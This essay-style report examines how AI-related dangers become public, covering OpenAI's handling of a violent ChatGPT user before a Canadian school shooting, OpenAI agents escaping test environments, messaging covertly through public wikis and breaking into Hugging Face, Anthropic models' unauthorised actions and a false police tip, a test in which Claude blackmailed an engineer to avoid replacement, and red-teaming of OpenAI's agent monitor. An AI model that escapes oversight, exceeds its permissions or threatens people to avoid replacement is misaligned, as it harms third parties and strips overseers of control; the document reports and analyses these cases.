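The main argument for a high threshold is privacy. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and some write about violence because they are drafting a thriller, studying history or frightened by the news. O'Leary wrote that the company had to protect the privacy of the vast majority who used its products responsibly. According to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, the *Journal* later reported on a meeting at which staff wanted to refer more cases to the authorities than the 15 to 30 a year OpenAI typically did, while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

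Suppose 1,000 accounts a year look as alarming as this one did, and one of their owners will go on to attack someone. Referring all of them might prevent the attack, but it would also bring police attention to 999 people who had written something disturbing and would never have hurt anyone. Whether OpenAI's threshold was reasonable depends heavily on the real proportion, which is unknown.

However, OpenAI would not have needed to establish that the user was dangerous before referring them to police. Police can ask whether there are guns in the house or whether anyone else has complained, while OpenAI's reviewers could judge only from the company's own records. The user had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox and joined discussions of gun videos. Police might have connected all of this activity, which no single company necessarily saw in full.

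The ban was also a weak substitute for a referral. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI says it found only after the attacker's name became public. Closing the first account kept the company from seeing further messages there but did not make the person any less dangerous.

Some of the employees who discussed the account in June 2025 thought the police should know, so objections to the decision are not based only on hindsight.

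### The apology and the new policy

O'Leary wrote that under the relaxed criteria OpenAI would refer the same account to the police "if it were discovered today". The company had begun revising those criteria with mental health and law enforcement experts several months earlier, before the shooting. It apparently did not recheck this account under the new criteria, since it contacted the police only after the attack. A review of recently banned accounts might have led it to warn the police in time.

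O'Leary also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which the automated system flags violent activity.

In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in a letter that a local newspaper published. He wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", according to *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

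OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, still sets the threshold at "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Reviewers now have more freedom to decide what meets it, and behavioural experts help with hard cases. The effect depends on how reviewers use that freedom, which outsiders cannot judge from the written policy, but O'Leary's letter committed the company to work on greater transparency about its police referrals.

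### The lawsuits

On 29 April families of those killed or injured filed seven lawsuits in the federal court in San Francisco. They accused OpenAI of negligence for not alerting the police and claimed that ChatGPT was a defective product, designed to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts" instead of challenging them, according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told NPR that he rejected treating chatbots as defective products, because he sees the cases as attempts to regulate speech. He also feared that strict rules would make chatbots less useful to people who need them.

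Thirty pupils, teachers and others who were at the school sued on 2 September, alleging that OpenAI's safety team had recommended a referral but was overruled by the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics. They believed that Chris Lehane, who heads the global affairs team, or someone under him made the decision and that Altman approved it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations or politics played any part (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

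Eby blamed the new lawsuits on OpenAI, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' cases by 18 September. Three days later British Columbia filed its own lawsuit. The province wants money for its recovery costs and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

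The motions to dismiss matter for disclosure as well as compensation. Discovery might make public the emails and meeting notes from June 2025, subject to any protective order, and these could settle who made the decision and on what grounds. If the court dismisses the cases first, the dispute may continue to rest on anonymous accounts and company denials.

Later press reports also made it harder to separate the danger posed by the user from the danger posed by the system. In September the magazine *Mother Jones* published what it described as the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, without disclosing its sources. It suggested that the chatbot had coached the attacker, according to The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying'* (2026). Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes a November media report alleging that ChatGPT had engaged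 in violent fantasies and given advice about weapons in the months before the shooting.

If these reports are accurate, ChatGPT's behaviour was part of the hazard. But they do not show that the employees who debated the case in June 2025 knew this, because some of the conversations may have taken place later, on the second account.

### Canada's response

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting in February, and the justice minister warned that the government would make changes if the company did not. In June the government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and have protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026).

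Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, welcomed the bill but objected that it did not require AI companies to report violent content to the police, a requirement the province had asked for, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). An opinion article in The Epoch Times, *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, argues instead that the bill's vague duties, backed by penalties of up to 3 per cent of global revenue, would push companies to monitor conversations and pass more of them to the police anyway.

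Both objections could be right. A company unsure of its duties might protect itself by sending the police many harmless conversations, while a clear duty to report credible threats might produce fewer but more useful referrals. The result would depend largely on how the law defined a credible threat, and OpenAI's staff had also disagreed about what counted as one.

After the *Mother Jones* article, Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). On 29 September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

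### Would the warnings have come out without deaths?

Uber's hazard was already partly visible because its cars were hitting things on public streets. But each collision could be mistaken for an ordinary traffic accident, and IEEE Spectrum reported that Arizona's officials had collected no safety information from the companies testing there. A less severe injury might eventually have drawn investigators, much as the Windsor incident exposed the defect in the DC-10's cargo door.

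Miller's email would have been less likely to come out if no one had died. Reporters covered it as a warning sent five days before a death. Without the death, it would have been a manager's complaint about damaged cars and careless staff. It might still have interested a reporter, since Uber was a prominent company planning to sell shares.

It is also unclear what Uber would have done with the warning. Critics accused the company of ignoring it, as in The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says*, but the executives had only three full working days between receiving the email and Herzberg's death. They could have stopped the tests at once. Their failure to do so shows that they did not treat the warning as an emergency, but it does not show that they had decided to do nothing.

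The debate at OpenAI was even less likely to become public. Outsiders could not have discovered the danger by testing ChatGPT, because it lay in one person's intentions. An employee who leaked the conversations to a newspaper would have exposed the private messages of someone who had not yet attacked anyone. If no attack had followed, the leak would have looked like a serious breach of privacy, and managers could have cited the user's harmlessness as proof that they were right.

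Engineers can check a warning about a machine by testing the machine, but a warning about a person is much harder to check without the kind of inquiry police can make. A newspaper would therefore have been a poor place to take it. The police were a better choice, but the employees who wanted to contact them needed their managers' agreement to use the company's referral process.

However, OpenAI could have disclosed its general practice without naming anyone. If it had published its threshold for reporting users to the police, the number of cases its reviewers escalated and the number it reported, outsiders could have questioned the policy before a user it had declined to report killed someone.

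## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In June 2025 the danger OpenAI's staff debated was a customer's intentions, but a year later it was the company's own models. OpenAI was testing them as *agents*, models that carry out long tasks on their own by running programs and looking things up. In July 2026 some of them left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

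The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July and injured nobody, so there is no first identified victim. Hugging Face, the affected company, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did.

### Five days in July

Hugging Face's own monitoring software flagged the intrusion. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that a system of AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish, taking several credentials and reaching some internal datasets. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and had reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not know whose model was responsible. It suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into misbehaving or one that anybody could download, and did not mention that a developer might have been running a test.

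OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) summarises a Reuters report that OpenAI employees began to see signs of an escape over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July about activity inside its research network, which staff did not at first connect with Hugging Face.

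On 20 July, OpenAI staff connected the agents to the attack on Hugging Face. They had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended and five days after Hugging Face's notice.

In that announcement OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the alert on 19 July, but the alert concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* called it unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack on Hugging Face if Hugging Face had not managed to analyse it. OpenAI might have, since its staff found the credentials in their own investigation, but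 they were investigating only because the agents had by then attacked OpenAI's network.

A week later, on 28 July, OpenAI added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It named none of them. Reuters identified one affected company, the cloud provider Modal, the same day, and Hugging Face then clarified that the agents had entered a Modal customer's application, not Modal's infrastructure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026) described attempts to breach four other companies. That goes further than OpenAI's update, which concerned individual accounts, two of which the agents had only read.

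### What staff had seen since May

Outsiders learned that the agents' unauthorized behavior had started before July when OpenAI gave a talk on 5 August at Black Hat, a computer security conference. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) dates the events from a video of the talk. In May, agents that were supposed to work separately had begun leaving one another messages on an internal server, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. Fortune (2026) reported on 6 August that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

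The talk described what the agents had done. What OpenAI's staff had noticed at the time came out on 26 August, in the technical report and in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter summary. Staff had three chances to see the danger before the intrusion:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access.
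- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test and recognised that agents were using the server both as an improvised message board and as a stepping stone into the network. They advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the server, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, removed the agents' access and repaired it.

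Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, and by 11 July they had broken into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's response on 5 and 6 July was close to a repair without disclosure. The company responsibly told the maker of the server software about a flaw that the agents had exploited, but did not publicly announce that agents had taken over one of OpenAI's servers. If the repair had worked, outsiders might never have heard about the takeover. Shimano and Johnson Health Tech also changed their products while complaints continued, though unlike OpenAI, they allegedly had reports of injuries by then.

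### Had anyone understood?

OpenAI attributes the missed chances to information not reaching the people who needed it. It wrote that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. It conceded that, with hindsight, some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

Several facts support this account. Letting the tests continue gave OpenAI no obvious advantage and exposed its own network to attack. If OpenAI had known that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, contacting Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July would have been a strange risk. The late-May observation concerned one agent, and models take unexpected shortcuts often enough in training that a busy team might have thought this was another one.

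This explanation fits the staff on call on 27 June less well. They knew the basic facts, having identified the message board and the route into the network, but they seem to have misjudged how far the agents might go. Robbie Miller had likewise described the danger to Uber's executives before Elaine Herzberg's death, though they had days to respond and OpenAI had two weeks.

The EPA's rule treats a company as informed once one knowledgeable employee is. By that rule, OpenAI had its first internal warning in late May, more than six weeks before the intrusion. The weeks of silence therefore count as concealment even if nobody intended to hide anything, but OpenAI had much less to disclose than the vinyl chloride producers, who had results from animal studies.

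The outside investigation could not settle what the staff had understood. OpenAI brought in two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July. That period excludes the team's observation in late May and the attack on OpenAI's systems that finally set off the alarm. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

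Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI set the terms of the review. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the review to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage was already gone. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, said that groups that do such reviews must consider how much scrutiny they can apply without losing access to the companies. Neither criticism shows that the findings were wrong. Federal investigators, however, did not need an invitation from McDonnell Douglas to examine the DC-10 after Windsor.

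OpenAI says the current version of its monitoring software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The software checks a model's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning that the model produces as it works, so it depends on that reasoning staying informative. Nolan reported that OpenAI evaluated its next model, Astra, and found a substantial decline in how much the chain of thought could reveal about potential misbehaviour.

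### Disclosures in September and October

After July, outsiders began searching the web for other traces of AI agents, and developers searched their own records. The table shows how the main incidents disclosed in September and October came to light.

| Incident | Who noticed first | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on DseWiki, May to early July | The wiki's moderator, on 2 June | Outside researchers and Reuters, 4 September | Three months after the moderator noticed |
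| Messages on more than ten other sites, mainly May to July | Outside researchers, as far as is known | The researchers and Reuters, 9 September | About two to four months |
| Unexpected actions involving US government sites, summer | Apparently OpenAI, which warned the agencies | OpenAI, 25 September | Probably two months or more |
| Another escape from a test environment, 20 September | OpenAI | OpenAI, 25 September | Five days |
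| False tip to Philadelphia police, July | Anthropic | Anthropic, 9 October | At least ten weeks |

DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In late August Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher, found more than 15,000 edits there by AI agents. The agents had swapped answers and tips for cheating on their tasks. About half had usernames suggesting a link with OpenAI, and the server logs pointed to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses.

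The wiki's moderator noticed the edits on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam, deleting pages, according to Willison's *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026). Like Hugging Face, the moderator saw the damage without knowing who had caused it. Hugging Face had a security team and published its findings within days, but the public did not learn of the link between the wiki edits and OpenAI until three months later.

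### Was the wiki episode concealed?

Seetharaman and Satter broke the story in a Reuters report, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. It cited two people who said OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. Four people said efforts to widen the internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI said claims that its legal team had discouraged investigation were false. A spokesperson said the wiki activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in the report on that incident.

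OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the wiki incident. It argued that the incident resembled others it had already made public and that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour. The first argument has some merit, because the Black Hat talk had already revealed that agents were passing messages to one another. But those messages were on OpenAI's own server. In the wiki incident, agents wrote to a stranger's website during tasks unrelated to hacking, and its operator spent hours cleaning up.

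Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Representative Greg Casar had also written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer their questions. This is stronger evidence of deliberate silence than anything known about May or June. On 28 July OpenAI said it had found no other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face breach, and it gave Reuters a similar answer in September. Those statements could be accurate, but a reader could not have inferred from them that thousands of messages were sitting on other people's websites.

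The evidence had been public on dozens of sites for months, and nobody outside had put it together. Willison found a cover-up hard to understand because the evidence was in plain view, but something on an obscure public page can stay hidden until someone has a reason to look.

It is also unclear when OpenAI found out. Nolan reported that Nightingale's researchers saw the agents' activity stop abruptly after visits from addresses tied to OpenAI. The main burst of edits ended on 22 June. If employees visited before then, someone at the company knew about the wiki before the Hugging Face intrusion, and more than ten weeks before the public did. But Reuters said the visits came after the episode, which fits its sources' account that officials learned of it only weeks before the story.

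On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when. Only a report sent before the Reuters story would clear OpenAI of concealment in the strict sense.

### More sites, and another escape

Two days later, Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* described the findings of six sets of investigators. One researcher listed 18 further sites and Von Arx's group listed 23, and Reuters could not verify every claim. The sites included a chemistry wiki that a schoolteacher had set up in 2008. Nolan's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) also described agents using other people's access keys to collect public crime statistics from an FBI site.

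OpenAI did not say whether it was contacting the sites' owners. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him. The company had contacted Hugging Face within a day of the July alert, but Hugging Face was a prominent business that had already published its own account. Nobody was likely to hear from the owners of obscure hobby sites unless a reporter called them.

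Later in September OpenAI published a framework for reporting such incidents, along with six reports of unexpected behaviour. On 25 September it disclosed that agents searching US government websites that summer had gone beyond their instructions, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). In one case agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. In another they used access keys they had found to collect data from the Department of Education.

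The Securities and Exchange Commission said the agents reached no nonpublic information, and the Department of Education found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department site. OpenAI had not confirmed this. The agencies' statements are reassuring about the damage, but they came after OpenAI's warning and do not show that either agency would have noticed without it.

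Some of the other incidents OpenAI acknowledged did affect individuals. Its agents had leaked private images from ChatGPT users to the internet, according to Kahn's *OpenAI says its AI agents escaped a secure 'sandbox' again last weekend* (2026). The company's August statement that no customer data was affected applied only to the Hugging Face incident.

Everything OpenAI reported before 25 September had happened by 20 July, when it shut down the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. On 25 September, it reported that an agent had gained unauthorised internet access on 20 September and sent queries to a public chatbot. This breach was much smaller, but it came a month after the company announced stronger safeguards. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models while it fixed the gap, its second such pause in three months.

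Five days is by far the shortest delay in the table, and the company had apparently found this incident itself. But its account may have been incomplete. Earlier that week Transluce had reported evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI had not replied to Fortune's questions about it.

### Anthropic's own search

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed similar incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first announcement. Some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The test environment was connected to the internet, although Claude's instructions described it as a simulation without internet access.

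Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and identified four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected. It found the incidents by going back through its own records, which means nobody had been watching closely enough to stop them at the time.

The mistaken setup does not fully explain the models' behaviour. Anthropic later altered one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, and its model Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though its output acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. The company said its models had kept to their assigned exercises, had not coordinated with other agents and had not hidden evidence. The comparison favours Anthropic, since OpenAI's agents had coordinated on a large scale, but it relies on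 Anthropic's assessment of its own models.

On 9 October Anthropic made a wider disclosure in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, and had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

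One of the incidents involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which in July submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026) covered the case. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

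That complaint covers two failures with different remedies. Anthropic was slow to notice the tip, and closer monitoring would have shortened that delay. It was then slow to tell the police, which was entirely within its control. The police had little chance of discovering the source themselves, because tip lines routinely receive messages from strangers. A more plausible tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person, and they would have had no reason to ask an AI company where it came from.

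## AI warnings made public without a victim, and the laws that bear on them

The warnings inside Uber and OpenAI became public after people had died. Other insiders at AI companies have made their warnings public before anyone suffered a physical injury, and some companies now publish evidence about the dangers of their own models or let outsiders look for it. California, the European Union and a few other governments have begun to protect employees who report such dangers.

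### Insiders who spoke up

In December 2023 Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, was testing the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his spare time. He found that it would draw violent and sexualised pictures and reported this to Microsoft. The company referred him to OpenAI, whose DALL-E 3 model powered the tool. Jones then posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to withdraw the model, and Microsoft's lawyers told him to take it down. He did so, but wrote to US senators in January 2024. On 6 March he published his letters to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator.

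CNBC tried the tool and got similar pictures, including some of teenagers with assault rifles. Microsoft started blocking some of the prompts within two days. Jones's warning was easy to check because anyone could use the generator, just as anyone could buy ranitidine. But OpenAI said the technique he reported in December did not bypass its safety systems.

Jones's case only partly belongs among warnings without victims. Days before he wrote to the senators, fake explicit images of the singer Taylor Swift had spread online, and the news site 404 Media traced them to a group that used Microsoft's tool. Jones had warned the companies before the images spread, but the public heard from him afterwards.

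Departing employees may stay quiet because speaking out could cost them money. In May 2024 Vox published documents showing that OpenAI could cancel the shares of departing staff who refused to sign a promise never to criticise it. The documents made it hard for the company to deny that the terms existed. Within days, OpenAI released former staff from the promise. William Saunders, a safety researcher who had resigned that February, later told a Senate committee that departing staff also had to keep the agreement itself secret, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

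In June 2024 Saunders and 12 other people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that uncontrolled AI could lead to human extinction and asked companies to stop punishing staff who raised concerns. The letter did not describe a particular test or failure, so readers had nothing to verify. Saunders was more specific at the Senate hearing in September, where he testified that for long periods hundreds of engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's internal controls and stolen its best models. That was one witness's account, though a regulator with access to the company's security logs could have checked it.

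Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, filed a lawsuit in June 2026. A lawsuit immediately puts an insider's account on the public record, but the account remains one side's allegations until the parties produce evidence, as with the Lochridges' countersuit about the Titan.

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that some AI company staff doubted anyone could release the strongest models safely. These doubts became public before any disaster. Tokyo Electric's tsunami estimate also concerned an event that had not yet happened, but it became public only after the disaster. However, a regulator can do much less with a doubt than with a calculated wave height.

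### What developers publish themselves

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it also published a system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks. In one test the model played an office assistant and read emails showing that an engineer who planned to replace it was having an affair. In one version of the scenario, it threatened to reveal the affair in 84 per cent of runs. The engineer was fictional, and nobody outside Anthropic had found the behaviour. Anthropic still released the model, with stricter safeguards that it adopted because of concern about biological weapons, not blackmail.

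More recent results look better but are harder to interpret. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. In a deliberately weakened test environment, the model used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that the model said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

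Volkswagen's cars also did well on tests their software could detect. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse when it thinks no one is testing it, but the 3.1 per cent figure may be a weaker guide to ordinary use than it appears.

Companies that sell shares have another reason to disclose risks, because investors can sue over what a prospectus leaves out. In November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover, according to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*. The complaint also cites a Google DeepMind paper that discusses harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Such statements are frank but very general, so a company can make them while keeping quiet about a particular failure, as OpenAI did about its agents' message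 board between May and July 2026.

### Evaluators with staff-like access

In 2026 outside evaluators made public one of the clearest cases of a specific weakness found without a victim. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks with deep access to the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), published on 22 October, describes several ways an agent could have avoided that system as it stood on 21 July. The researchers also found that, when testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards.

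OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) states that the company now monitors every such run, and every evaluation, of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The public therefore learned of the gap and at least part of the fix at the same time. It's less clear that the gap surfaced in time, because the break-in at Hugging Face had already shown that OpenAI was not watching its agents closely enough.

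In October and November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both made outside access more regular:

- Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.
- OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay before publication.

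Redaction and delay are reasonable in principle, because a report on how an agent could escape monitoring might help someone exploit the weakness. But they also let a company influence what outsiders learn during the weeks when a warning matters most. Much depends on how narrowly companies define confidential information, which readers of a redacted report cannot judge.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners have legal authority, so a bank cannot remove them, but METR has access because Anthropic agreed to give it.

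### What California's SB 53 protects

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

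*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the Institute for Law and AI, explains that California law bars employers from retaliating against any employee who reports a violation of the law to a government agency. SB 53 adds to the violations employees can report. For example, a large developer breaks the law if it makes materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or fails to follow its own published plan.

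A danger that breaks no law is different. SB 53 protects a report about that kind of danger only if it comes from an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and only if it concerns a *catastrophic risk*. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arise in one of these ways:

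- The model gives someone expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

This protection would therefore not cover an employee who feared that a model might kill 49 people, that a human might direct a huge cyberattack, or that hundreds of people might die in many separate incidents.

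Companies have their own duty to report, but it mostly begins after harm. They must tell California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) about a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident defined in the law require an injury, a loss or some other harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

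The Hugging Face intrusion probably would not qualify. It injured nobody, and although the agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, a lawyer would have to show that the agents deceived the company and made a catastrophe materially more likely.

Most of the public cannot read the reports because the act exempts them, along with reports from covered employees, from California's public records law. Officials may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027 the OES must publish an annual summary with the information anonymised and combined. Large developers must also send the OES regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

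### Do employees have to wait for harm?

The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways, which cover contractors as well as employees and any safety hazard, including one that has not yet hurt anyone. It concluded that SB 53 protects fewer workers, in narrower circumstances and only after harm. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, told the paper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a danger would cause.

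LawAI's reading is more favourable on this point and closer to the text. A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that a catastrophic risk exists, not proof. Any employee can also report a misleading safety statement before anyone is hurt. The Public Press acknowledged an exception for predicted catastrophes, but its table comparing the laws simply listed reports made before harm as "Not protected".

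The two largely agree on practical effects. LawAI worries that people will stay silent because nobody can easily calculate whether a new kind of danger will kill more than 50 people. It also finds the definition of a covered employee ambiguous, since it could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team. A worker who guesses wrong could lose their job and have to argue in court that the law protected them.

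Contractors probably have no protection, although a few who work full-time for one developer might persuade a court to treat them as employees. AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. Sugaoka, who exposed the cracks at Tokyo Electric, worked for a contractor too.

Early drafts of the bill covered contractors, advisers and board members. According to the Public Press, amendments in the first week of September 2025 removed them. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version, saying that overly broad protection would let more people use it unfairly against companies and put trade secrets at risk. That concern is fair for disclosures to journalists but weaker for disclosures to the attorney general, who can keep a trade secret.

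In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch object that the law puts the heaviest responsibility on employees. Developers must assess catastrophic risk, but they don't have to report the specifics of a danger until it has caused harm. Ganz and Koch also note that legislators cut protections for outside evaluators at the last minute, so a confidentiality agreement can still stop an evaluator from warning a regulator. Koch runs a charity that supports AI whistleblowers, but their account of these gaps matches LawAI's.

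Reporting to the state also carries risks. LawAI found no requirement that the attorney general's office keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. The attorney general also has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and the OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Lochridge had similar problems when he reported the Titan to an agency that handled retaliation complaints rather than submersible safety.

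Under SB 53, a developer that retaliates against an employee for reporting a danger faces a state fine of up to $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations. The employee can also sue for damages and ask a judge to stop the retaliation, and these remedies are probably a stronger deterrent than the fine. Large developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously within the company, send them monthly updates on their reports and brief the board every quarter. But the law does not explicitly protect an employee who warns the public, even when the danger is imminent.

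### Europe, other states and Congress

European law protects some public disclosures. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the act, from August 2026. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Authorities must keep the reporter's identity confidential. A whistleblower may go public if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if there is reason to believe the public is in imminent danger.

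To be protected by the EU's whistleblower directive, a person must reasonably suspect a breach of EU law, but the breach need not have happened yet. The directive's main weakness is that it would probably be little help to an engineer in San Francisco whose American employer dismissed them for reporting. The engineer could still send a report to the EU's AI Office, which opened a channel for this purpose in November 2025.

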